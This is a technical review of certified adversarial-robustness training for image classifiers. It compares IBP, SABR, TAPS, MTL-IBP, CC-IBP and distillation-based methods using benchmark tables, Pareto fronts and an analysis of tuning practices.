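
| Training loss | Standard (%) | Under attack (%) | Certified (%) | Verification time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 97.60 | 93.37 | 93.15 | 2.3 |
| TAPS × IBP, TAPS weight 5 | 97.94 | 94.01 | 93.62 | 6.9 |
| TAPS × IBP, TAPS weight 20 | 98.75 | 94.33 | 82.67 | 73.7 |
| TAPS alone | 98.50 | 94.50 | 17.50 | 817.1 |

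The last two rows cover only part of the test set, because verification ran into a two-day limit. Training on the TAPS loss alone gave a network that resisted attacks slightly better than the others but the verifier could seldom certify. Mao and colleagues added the IBP loss because, they say, a network has to be certifiable as well as robust. They thereby concede much of De Palma's point, since their reasoning implies that a good estimate of the worst-case loss isn't enough to produce a network that a verifier can handle.

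### Measuring the estimate with branch-and-bound

De Palma and colleagues tested the idea on CNN7. They held out the last 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained on the rest with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR. For each loss and radius, they tried five values of α (λ for SABR), ranging from 0.001 to 0.03 at 2/255 and from 0.3 to 0.7 at 8/255.

They approximated the worst-case loss with a branch-and-bound loss. They ran branch-and-bound for 15 seconds on each of the nine logit differences and put the resulting lower bounds into the cross-entropy formula. They kept the verifier running after it had proved a difference positive, to make the bound as tight as possible. This takes up to 135 seconds per image, and they did it for only 100 held-out images.

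For each network, the researchers computed the average of the training loss minus the branch-and-bound loss, which is positive if the training loss overestimates the branch-and-bound loss on average. The α with the average nearest zero gives the closest estimate. They defined the best trade-off as the α with the lowest sum of the standard loss and the branch-and-bound loss. The best trade-off networks come from the CIFAR-10 tuning comparison, and the researchers retrained and tested the closest-estimate networks in the same way.

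| Radius | Loss | Closest estimate: α | Standard / certified (%) | Best trade-off: α | Standard / certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.003 | 81.93 / 61.12 | 0.01 | 79.95 / 63.70 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.003 | 79.86 / 62.43 | 0.007 | 79.26 / 63.33 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.003 | 81.48 / 60.01 | 0.01 | 79.69 / 63.33 |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.7 | 51.45 / 35.29 | 0.5 | 53.62 / 35.11 |
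| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.3 | 57.15 / 33.84 | 0.3 | 57.15 / 33.84 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.7 | 51.95 / 35.01 | 0.4 | 57.23 / 33.47 |

The α that gives the closest estimate of the branch-and-bound loss differs from the α that gives the best trade-off in five of the six cases. At 2/255, the best trade-off came from losses that overestimate the branch-and-bound loss. For CC-IBP, moving from the closest estimate to the best trade-off lowered standard accuracy by 1.98 points and raised certified accuracy by 2.58 points. At 8/255, the best trade-off came from losses that underestimate the branch-and-bound loss.

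The result at 2/255 is the more reliable one because the branch-and-bound loss, used in place of the worst-case loss, is an upper bound on it. A training loss that exceeds the branch-and-bound loss on average must therefore exceed the worst-case loss on average by at least as much. The best networks at 2/255 were trained with such losses, so a better verifier could not reverse the finding that their losses were too high.

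That argument doesn't work at 8/255, because a training loss below the branch-and-bound loss can still equal or exceed the true worst-case loss. The best α for CC-IBP and SABR was lower than the α that matched the branch-and-bound loss, but the α that matches the true worst-case loss is probably lower too. The best trade-off at this radius could therefore be the closest estimate of the true loss. The tested range of α adds some uncertainty. The closest estimates were at 0.7, the highest value tested, for CC-IBP and SABR, and at 0.3, the lowest, for MTL-IBP, so the α that gives the closest estimate could lie outside the range in each case.

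Neither column beats the other on both accuracies in any of the five cases. The choice of "best" depends on adding two losses with equal weight. Somebody who cared only about certified accuracy at 8/255 would prefer SABR's closest estimate, which is 1.54 points higher. But at 2/255 the closest estimate gives lower certified accuracy with all three losses, so it is not the right target there even by that measure.

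The test also covers only one architecture and one dataset, and it estimates the error from 100 images. Large errors in opposite directions can average to nearly zero, as in the TAPS example, where three of the four searches were wrong. De Palma and colleagues also computed the root mean square error, in which errors can't cancel, but they used the plain average to choose the networks for the test set. The experiment can't rule out that a loss that is close on every image would do better than one that is close only on average.

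The α that gives the closest estimate is still a rough guide to the best α, so tuning could start there and search nearby. From one radius to the other, the α for the closest estimate rises from 0.003 to 0.3–0.7, and the best α also rises sharply. In all six cases, the two values are within a factor of about 3.5 of each other.

### Boxes outside the target region

The same experiment counts against SABR's small-box explanation in another way, because at 2/255 the enlarged training radius of 4.2/255 can put the small box outside the target region. With λ = 0.01, the box has a radius of only 0.042/255, so it contains no allowed input if the attack moves even one of the 3,072 coordinates more than 2.042/255 from the original image. The attack probably does this on nearly every image. Such a box can't contain the worst allowed input, yet this version of SABR beat the original.

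In the branch-and-bound test, the λ whose loss best matched the stand-in for the worst-case loss did not give the best trade-off. This counts against one way the small-box explanation could be defended, which is to say that the value of the loss matters more than the location of the box. On this view, a point outside the region might be just as good for training if its loss is about the same as that of the worst point inside.

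Müller and colleagues had also tried boxes that extend outside the region. They trained five variants of SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with λ = 0.05 and evaluated them, along with standard SABR, on 1,000 test images. The table omits one variant, which I discuss below it.

| Position of the small box | Standard (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Around a PGD point, moved inside the region (standard SABR) | 80.4 | 61.0 |
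| Around a PGD point, allowed to stick out | 80.0 | 61.9 |
| Around an FGSM point | 80.8 | 58.2 |
| Around the original picture | 82.5 | 27.4 |
| Around a random point | 84.1 | 28.3 |

Letting the box stick out raised certified accuracy by 0.9 points, which is only nine of the 1,000 images. These boxes stuck out by at most a twentieth of the radius, so the test was much milder than De Palma's. The last two rows show that the box has to be near a point where the network does badly, which both explanations predict.

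The remaining variant replaced IBP inside the small box with CROWN-IBP, which generally gives tighter bounds. Standard accuracy stayed almost the same at 80.3%, but certified accuracy fell to 56.7%. Tighter bounds should have helped if closeness to the worst case were all that mattered. Müller and colleagues attribute the drop to the harder optimisation problem, which is consistent with their view that a loss has to be both accurate and easy to minimise. The second condition makes their view harder to refute, because any tight loss that does badly can be explained as hard to minimise.

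Their own best network at 2/255 also departed from the small-box argument. For that network, they multiplied the output interval of every undecided ReLU by 0.8, so the result was no longer a guaranteed bound even inside the small box. With the retuned TinyImageNet settings, IBP covers even less of the region.

### How later papers use the explanation

Neither group of designers seems to have published a direct reply to the branch-and-bound test. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that shares authors with TAPS, describes STAPS as a way to reduce regularisation further and the losses of De Palma and colleagues as a family that interpolates between PGD and IBP training. The claim that a loss reduces regularisation is weaker than the claim that it estimates the worst case closely, and is compatible with both explanations.

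Other papers still use the small-box explanation. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025), which trains networks to stay certifiable after compression, uses SABR as its certified loss on the grounds that smaller boxes cause smaller errors and so give higher accuracy. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) applies the idea to variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a box a tenth as wide as the full one lowered the error without an attack from 0.0062 to 0.0054 and the certified error from 0.0153 to 0.0151. Most of the gain was in the error without an attack, as with SABR on classifiers. But shrinking the box also brings the loss closer to the adversarial loss, so De Palma's explanation predicts the same gain.

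## The view that tuning explains much of the difference between methods

De Palma and colleagues raised SABR's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet by more than five points just by changing two of its settings. Other methods might gain as much from retuning, but most papers compare a new, carefully tuned method with numbers copied from earlier work. Two later projects retuned the main methods under common conditions and found that the newer methods keep most of their lead over IBP at small radii but almost none at large ones.

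### Six methods in one codebase

For *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev rewrote IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP in a single library. Every method trains CNN7 with the same initialisation and regulariser, and for the same number of epochs on each benchmark. MN-BaB then verifies every network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They tuned each method by grid search for the highest certified accuracy, treating any gain in standard accuracy as a bonus. Each cell of the table gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

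| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94 / 98.21 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | 99.16 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
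| STAPS | 99.11 / 98.47 | 98.74 / 93.64 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

The next table shows how much the recent methods' lead over IBP shrank. The lead is the best certified accuracy among SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP minus that of IBP, calculated first from the earlier published numbers and then from the retuned ones.

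| Benchmark | Lead over IBP, earlier papers (points) | Lead over IBP, retuned (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

At the two large radii, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy shrank by more than 70%, and what remains is smaller than the variation between training runs. Over three runs at 8/255, IBP averaged 34.99% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP 35.23%, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.18. MTL-IBP's lead in standard accuracy at that radius, however, grew from 4.41 points to 5.77. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the lead in certified accuracy fell by only a fifth, and on TinyImageNet it hardly changed.

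A better verifier would not help the MTL-IBP network much at 8/255. Attacks fail on 36.02% of images and MN-BaB certifies 35.41%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.61 percentage points. Any larger improvement has to come from a more robust network. The adversarial training method EDAC produced one that withstood attacks on 42.48% of images, but MN-BaB could not certify any of the first ten images for it.

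The choice of verifier also explains almost none of the differences between recent papers. MN-BaB and OVAL, the verifier that De Palma's group used, gave different results on 15 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255.

### How much came from tuning and how much from code

*CTBENCH* also changed how the code handles BatchNorm. Some earlier implementations used one set of BatchNorm statistics for the clean loss and another for the attack, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks. The new library sets the statistics once per batch, which allowed a clean loss to be added to the total. The weight on that loss is one more setting to tune, and *CTBENCH* states that the gains from code and from tuning therefore can't be cleanly separated.

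They give one example, plain IBP on MNIST at 0.3, which had a published certified accuracy of 93.10%. The new code reached 93.18% with the same settings and 93.80% after tuning, so nearly all of the gain came from tuning. A test on a smaller five-layer network suggests that the code also matters. With identical settings, IBP certified 92.88% of images in the new code and 81.81% in De Palma's. The settings came from tuning on CNN7 and may have suited the new code better, but an 11-point gap is still a reason to be wary of comparing numbers across codebases.

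Even this systematic tuning missed good settings. For SABR, the researchers mostly kept the box sizes from earlier papers, and when they changed them, they tried larger ones. On TinyImageNet they used λ = 0.4 and certified 20.96% of images, while De Palma and colleagues had already reached 25.85% with λ = 0.01. MTL-IBP's lead of 6.77 points over SABR on this benchmark is therefore largely due to which settings the researchers searched.

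The best MTL-IBP setting on TinyImageNet gave the clean loss a weight of 0.3, the adversarial loss 0.665 and the verified loss 0.035. At α = 0 the combined loss would usually be lower than the adversarial loss, so this family of losses isn't strictly expressive. The setting still certified more images than the strictly expressive version in De Palma's benchmark table (27.73% against 26.09%), though its standard accuracy was lower.

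### Comparing whole fronts

Comparing one network per method doesn't show which method is better when the networks trade off standard and certified accuracy differently. At 2/255, the retuned MTL-IBP network has 78.82% standard and 64.41% certified accuracy, while De Palma's has 80.11% and 63.24%, so neither is better on both. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared Pareto fronts. A network is on a method's front if no other network trained with that method is at least as good on both accuracies and better on at least one.

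The search covered 12 to 14 settings per method at once, including the optimiser, the learning rate, the length of each training phase and the radii used for the bounds and for the attack.

1. Train ten networks with random settings. Record the standard accuracy of each and the share of images that IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN can certify, because branch-and-bound would take too long at this stage.
2. Fit a statistical model (a Gaussian process) to each accuracy. It predicts the result of untried settings and how uncertain that prediction is.
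3. Train the network whose settings promise the largest increase in the area under the front, then update the models. Continue up to 100 networks.
4. Repeat the search with two more random seeds and merge the three fronts.
5. Drop near-duplicates, run the complete verifier αβ-CROWN on the remaining networks for up to 1,000 seconds per image, and build the final front from those results.

For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the search took about 237 hours and the final verification about 1,300. A 100-second limit would have cut verification to 208 hours and left the front almost unchanged.

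The table gives three networks from each front, one from each end and one from the middle, except for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, whose front has only two networks.

| Benchmark | Method | Highest standard accuracy | Middle | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
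| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 77.69 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 55.03 / 34.72 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 58.12 / 31.55 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 56.87 / 32.83 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
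| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.80 / 30.45 | – | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 42.27 / 23.13 | 42.10 / 27.42 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 / 20.71 | 31.21 / 20.96 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 / 20.79 | 32.12 / 21.60 | 31.92 / 21.82 |

Among all the networks at 2/255, only those trained with SABR and MTL-IBP are on the joint Pareto front. SABR does better at high standard accuracy, where its middle network beats MTL-IBP's first by 0.42 points of standard and 1.29 points of certified accuracy. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, but only by 0.12 points. Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points across seeds and ignore differences smaller than that, so MTL-IBP's 0.12-point lead is too small to be meaningful, while SABR's 1.29-point lead is probably real.

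The same two methods form the joint front on TinyImageNet, with a wider gap between them. SABR reaches up to 2.5 points more standard accuracy, while MTL-IBP reaches 1.81 points more certified accuracy than the best SABR network. The newly tuned MTL-IBP networks also beat the best earlier MTL-IBP results by about 2 points of standard accuracy and 3 of certified accuracy. This gain, from a new search with the same formula, is larger than the difference between any two of the three simple losses in De Palma's TinyImageNet results.

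All four methods contribute to the joint front at 8/255. MTL-IBP and SABR lead where certified accuracy is high, and IBP and CROWN-IBP lead where standard accuracy is high. SABR's and MTL-IBP's fronts stop near 59% standard accuracy, while IBP's continues to 62.20%. The differences are modest throughout. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP performed so similarly that Kaulen and colleagues suspect this kind of training has a performance ceiling.

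Some of the methods can probably do better than their fronts show. The search kept α and λ between 0.001 and 0.5, and many of the best networks are at one of those limits. Both MTL-IBP networks on TinyImageNet have α = 0.001 to three decimals, and SABR's most certifiable network at 8/255 has λ = 0.5. De Palma's SABR network with λ = 0.7 reached 35.01% certified accuracy at that radius, so SABR's front might extend a little further.

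The search's use of fast verifiers is a bigger problem at 2/255, where branch-and-bound raises certified accuracy so much. Among the MTL-IBP networks on that front, the rank correlation between certified accuracy under the fast verifiers and final certified accuracy was only 0.33, against 0.98 at 8/255. The search also rejected any network for which the fast verifiers certified less than 40% of images. For the best MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH*, CROWN-IBP certifies 23.31% of images and MN-BaB certifies 64.41%. Full CROWN is tighter than CROWN-IBP, but if it doesn't reach 40% on such a network, the search would have rejected one of the best networks known at this radius.

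### Older mixtures with the same tuning budget

The earlier evidence for expressive losses did not include a non-expressive method with an equal tuning budget. These fronts include two, IBP and CROWN-IBP. The networks trained with them in the search mix the verified loss with the clean loss instead of an adversarial loss, so neither method is expressive if the lower end of the mix has to be a real adversarial loss.

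CROWN-IBP gained the most from the search at 2/255. In De Palma's benchmark table, it trailed MTL-IBP by 8.59 points of standard accuracy and 9.27 points of certified accuracy. After the search, its most certifiable network trails MTL-IBP's middle network by 3.54 points of standard accuracy and 3.60 of certified accuracy. Poor tuning therefore caused more than half of the original gap, and the remaining gap is too large to be due to chance.

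IBP is the cleaner comparison, because its loss is nearly the same as MTL-IBP's without the attack. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy beats IBP's most accurate network by 3.84 points of standard accuracy and 10.32 points of certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP leads by almost nine points of certified accuracy. These results are the best support in either project for De Palma's choice of an adversarial loss at the lower end, at least when the radius is small.

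These fronts confirm that the attack matters little at 8/255. MTL-IBP's most certifiable network beats IBP's by only 0.89 points in standard accuracy and 0.39 points in certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress has stalled at large radii and that future work should concentrate there. But much of the strength of their IBP baseline comes from the clean loss. The result is therefore evidence against the need for an attack at this radius, but much weaker evidence against mixing losses.

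### Whether the formula matters after a full search

Kaulen and colleagues ran the same search on CIFAR-10 for CC-IBP and Exp-IBP, which is the most direct test yet of whether the three simple formulas differ. They published the fronts only as plots and used only incomplete verifiers. At 2/255, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP did about equally well, with CC-IBP better at high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP better at high certified accuracy. Exp-IBP was slightly worse. At 8/255, all three were close, but MTL-IBP's front dominated the other two.

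The ranking at 2/255 is weak evidence because the fast verifiers predicted the final order of the MTL-IBP networks poorly. They predicted the order better at 8/255, which makes that ranking more reliable, but the differences were small and each network came from a single run. The result fits De Palma's view that the choice of formula has a minor effect, though MTL-IBP had a small edge that De Palma's own experiments hadn't shown.

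Exp-IBP's lead on ImageNet64 also seems to come from tuning. To save computing time, De Palma and colleagues ran branch-and-bound there only on networks with α of at least 0.05, and they acknowledge that this favours Exp-IBP. Nobody has checked whether tuning explains the lead, because neither of the later projects included ImageNet64.

The networks in *CTBENCH* also tend to fail on the same images, because some images are harder to certify whichever loss trains the network. At 8/255, all six methods failed to certify 5,206 of the 10,000 test images, and all six certified 2,268. If their failures had been independent, those counts would have been about 766 and 18.

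### How much α controls

De Palma's argument gives α the central role, so it matters how much of a front can be traced by varying α alone. Kaulen and colleagues computed their importance scores with fANOVA, which fits a model that predicts accuracy from the settings, then divides the variation in its predictions among those settings. For MTL-IBP, α was very important on every benchmark, as was λ for SABR. The training and attack radii also had a large influence on many benchmarks, and the longer warm-up helped MTL-IBP at 2/255.

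A setting can have a high importance score because it moves a network along the front or because bad values of it ruin the network, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. The settings of individual networks are more informative. In this table, radii are multiples of the evaluation radius.

| Method and radius | Standard / certified (%) | α or λ | Training radius | Attack radius | Attack steps |
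|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 55.03 / 34.72 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 51.87 / 35.74 | 0.488 | 1.102 | 1 | 10 |
| SABR, 2/255 | 83.10 / 60.03 | 0.012 | 1.144 | 2.64 | 6 |
| SABR, 2/255 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 0.012 | 1.547 | 2.85 | 4 |

The two SABR networks have the same λ to three decimals, yet one has a certified accuracy four points higher. Of the two MTL-IBP networks, the one with the slightly lower α should be less certifiable, but its certified accuracy is a point higher. Other settings, such as the learning rate, also differ, so we can't attribute these differences to the training radius from the table. The table does show that networks far apart on a front can have nearly the same α.

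Enlarging the training radius can have much the same effect as raising α. On the small example network, an IBP box of radius 1.2 instead of 1 lowers the bound on z from −0.5 to −1 and raises the verified loss from 0.974 to 1.313. If the attack point stays at x = 1, the MTL-IBP loss at α = 0.5 rises from 0.644 to 0.813. Reaching 0.813 with the original box would require α = 0.757. A larger attack radius instead raises the adversarial loss, which shifts the balance of the mixture the other way.

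Kaulen and colleagues also tested the effect of varying α alone. They took De Palma's MTL-IBP settings for CIFAR-10, trained with 20 values of α from 10⁻⁶ to 1, and compared the results with the full search using CROWN. At 8/255 the full search only matched this baseline, so varying α traces nearly the whole front at that radius, provided that the other settings already have good values. At 2/255 the full search could beat the baseline, so the other settings matter too.

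This supports a modest claim for expressivity. A simple mixture with one coefficient is a strong method, and varying that coefficient gives a useful range of trade-offs. But the best trade-offs come from tuning several settings together, some of which change the adversarial and verified losses themselves, and expressivity doesn't help with choosing those.

### Tuning on the test images

Both projects chose settings by their results on the same test images they used to report accuracy, which is common practice. De Palma and colleagues did this for their benchmark table too, to stay comparable with earlier papers. The practice inflates results because the top score among many networks is partly due to luck. Suppose ten settings give equally good networks, and chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, about what De Palma and colleagues measured for CC-IBP at 8/255.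 If the variation is roughly normal, the best of the ten will look about 0.46 points better than it is, on average.

Kaulen and colleagues measured the effect of tuning on test images by repeating their CIFAR-10 searches with a validation set, a random fifth of the training images. At 2/255, the front tuned on test images strictly dominated the front tuned on validation images for every method, and the same was almost always true at 8/255. They conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated how well these methods generalise. If the validation-tuned networks trained on only the remaining 40,000 images, part of the gap would come from having less data.

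Their own fronts also include runs that did well by chance, because the search trains each setting only once. When they retrained the networks at 2/255 with three seeds and averaged the results, some networks were worse on both accuracies than others on the same front.

De Palma found much less inflation when checking for it. At both radii, both accuracies of CC-IBP with α chosen on held-out images were within 0.2 points of those of the version tuned on the test set. But De Palma chose among only five values of α, so luck could inflate the result only a little, whereas the 2026 search involved choosing among 300 networks per method.

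The inflation matters most when a heavily tuned new method is compared with an old result that nobody has retuned, which is how most papers in this field have measured progress. Equal budgets, like the 300 networks per method in the 2026 search, remove much of the advantage of heavier tuning, although the absolute accuracies are still too high.

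## The view that the adversarial half should learn from a robust teacher

Tuning changes how much of each loss goes into the mixture. Two papers from 2026 instead change the adversarial loss, using a second network that attacks seldom fool. Both report higher certified accuracy than the retuned mixtures on every shared benchmark. The gains are clearest at small radii. The largest gap between the two new methods comes mostly from a weak reproduction of one of them.

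Knowledge distillation trains a network, the student, to match the outputs or internal activations of an already trained network, the teacher. The teacher gives a probability for every class, so its outputs contain more information than the label. For example, the student can learn that one picture of a cat looks a little like a dog and nothing like a truck.

The teachers are adversarially trained, so they are accurate but hard to certify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses one teacher that classifies 88.23% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and withstands AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, on 73.26% at a radius of 2/255. The verifier certified it on only 1.2% of the first 500 images.

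### AD-CERT: soft labels at the attack point

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, keep the weighted average of MTL-IBP and replace its adversarial loss. Let q_i be the probability that the teacher gives class i on the unperturbed image, and p_i the probability that the student gives class i at the attack point. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

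(1 − α)·KL(q ‖ p) + α·V, with KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q_i · log(q_i / p_i).

The KL divergence measures how far p is from q, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The attack targets the student, the teacher's weights stay fixed, and V is the usual IBP loss with the true label. Splitting the logarithm gives

KL(q ‖ p) = −Σ q_i · log p_i + Σ q_i · log q_i.

The first sum is the student's cross-entropy at the attack point, with the teacher's probabilities as the label. The second sum depends only on the teacher, so it doesn't affect the student's gradient. The KL term therefore trains the student exactly as adversarial training with soft labels would, with gradient p_i − q_i with respect to the score of class i. If the teacher gave all its probability to the correct class, the second sum would be zero, the first would be the ordinary adversarial loss, and AD-CERT would be the same as MTL-IBP.

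On the small example network, the attack gets stuck at x = 1, where the student gives the correct class a probability of 0.731. Suppose the teacher gives that class 0.9. The KL term is then 0.088, compared with 0.313 for the adversarial loss, and its derivative for the harmless weight a is 0.169 instead of 0.269. At α = 0.5, the total derivative for a is 0.396, compared with 0.446 for MTL-IBP, while the derivative for b, the weight that matters, stays at 0.311.

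Ordinary cross-entropy keeps decreasing as the correct class's logit rises further above the others. The KL term is lowest at a finite logit difference, here log(0.9/0.1) = 2.197, and increases beyond it. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the objective smoother.

It also means the KL term need not be a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If a student has a logit difference of 5 everywhere in the box, its worst-case loss is 0.007, but its KL term with the same teacher is 0.182. If IBP's bound is tight on that network, V is also 0.007, and raising α lowers the loss. AD-CERT still equals V when α = 1, but it doesn't equal the adversarial loss when α = 0 and it can decrease as α increases, so it falls outside the strict definition of expressivity. Melis and colleagues call the KL term a "surrogate" for the lower bound and describe the departure as intentional.

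### CC-Dist: matching the teacher's features

CC-Dist, the main method in De Palma's paper, keeps CC-IBP whole and adds a distillation term. That term compares features, the activations that feed the last layer, instead of class probabilities. Let t_j be feature j of the teacher on the unperturbed image and h_j(x′) the student's feature at a point x′. The ideal term would be the worst-case distance

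max over x′ in the box of Σ (h_j(x′) − t_j)².

This is as hard to compute as the worst-case loss, and the same two approximations are available. The distance at the attack point is a lower bound. IBP gives an interval for each feature, and summing the squared distance to whichever end lies further from t_j gives an upper bound. CC-Dist moves between the two by shrinking each IBP interval towards the student's feature at the attack point:

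low_j = (1 − α)·h_j(x_adv) + α·(IBP lower end),
high_j = (1 − α)·h_j(x_adv) + α·(IBP upper end).

The distillation term R is the sum of max((low_j − t_j)², (high_j − t_j)²) over the features, and the training loss is CC-IBP + β·R. De Palma proves that R rises continuously from the lower bound to the upper bound as α goes from 0 to 1. In nearly all the experiments, β is 5 divided by the number of features.

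CC-Dist uses the same α in both parts because passing the shrunken intervals through the last layer gives exactly the mixed logit differences of CC-IBP. In the example network, the features ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are 1 and 0 at the attack point x = 1, and IBP bounds each by [0, 1]. At α = 0.5 the shrunken intervals are [0.5, 1] and [0, 0.5]. The lowest logit difference they allow is 2 − 1 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same value CC-IBP gets by mixing the logit differences directly.

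The teacher has the same CNN7 architecture as the student. De Palma trains it with 10 PGD steps for 30 epochs (100 on TinyImageNet). This adds about 37 minutes to a 4.5-hour run on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, training the teacher and then the student takes almost 70% longer than training CC-IBP alone.

### The benchmark results

Each accuracy cell in the table lists standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, both in percent. The last column is the MTL-IBP result from *CTBENCH*, which Melis and colleagues use as a baseline.

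| | AD-CERT | CC-Dist | MTL-IBP, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25 / 98.53 | – | 99.18 / 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85 / 93.98 | – | 98.74 / 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 81.55 / 64.60 | 78.82 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 43.78 / 27.88 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | – | 28.17 / 13.96 | – |
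| Architecture | CNN7 | CNN7 | CNN7 |
| Verifier | αβ-CROWN | OVAL | MN-BaB |
| Time limit per image | 1,000 s, of which 400 s for branch-and-bound | 600 s | 1,000 s |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy on every benchmark where it appears except CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where SortNet reaches 40.39%. CC-Dist has higher standard accuracy. On TinyImageNet, its certified accuracy is 0.31 points lower than AD-CERT's and its standard accuracy is 3.72 points higher, a tradeoff many users would prefer.

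AD-CERT's gains on MNIST are negligible. The best earlier certified accuracies were TAPS's 98.52% at a radius of 0.1 and 93.95% at 0.3, and AD-CERT beats them by one image and three images out of 10,000, respectively.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues trained three networks per method. AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy with a spread of 0.15, and MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% with a spread of 0.90. The three MTL-IBP runs in *CTBENCH* varied less and averaged 35.23%. AD-CERT's advantage of about half a point is small but probably real. Melis and colleagues ran AD-CERT only once on each of the other benchmarks. At 2/255, its result is 0.65 points above CC-Dist's six-run average. Chance alone would seldom produce that gap if AD-CERT varies as little as CC-Dist does.

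De Palma offers stronger evidence, with six runs of CC-Dist and six of CC-IBP on each benchmark. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | CC-IBP: standard | CC-Dist: standard | CC-IBP: certified | CC-Dist: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 ± 0.29 | 81.59 ± 0.15 | 63.51 ± 0.25 | 64.43 ± 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 ± 0.32 | 55.18 ± 0.25 | 34.89 ± 0.39 | 35.05 ± 0.50 |
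| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 ± 0.40 | 43.86 ± 0.21 | 26.45 ± 0.24 | 27.61 ± 0.21 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41 ± 0.95 | 28.62 ± 0.94 | 13.56 ± 0.15 | 14.12 ± 0.19 |

The teacher raises standard accuracy on all four benchmarks by more than chance can explain. It also raises certified accuracy by 0.56 to 1.16 points on the three benchmarks with small radii. At 8/255, the certified gain is 0.16 points, which is well within the noise.

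### Whether the baselines had the same chance

On CIFAR-10, De Palma ran CC-Dist and CC-IBP in the same code with the same α and ℓ1 coefficient, taken from the 2024 settings for CC-IBP. The comparison is fair except that De Palma trained several teachers and kept the one whose student did best on the evaluation images. This gave CC-Dist an extra round of selection that CC-IBP could not have.

On the two larger datasets, De Palma retuned the baseline too, and it improved a lot. On ImageNet64, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.005 raised CC-IBP's standard accuracy from 19.62% to 25.94% and its certified accuracy from 11.87% to 13.69%. The new network's last hidden layer is also twice as wide, which may account for some of the gain. Both new accuracies exceed Exp-IBP's from 2024, which supports the suspicion that Exp-IBP's lead on that dataset came from the choice of α.

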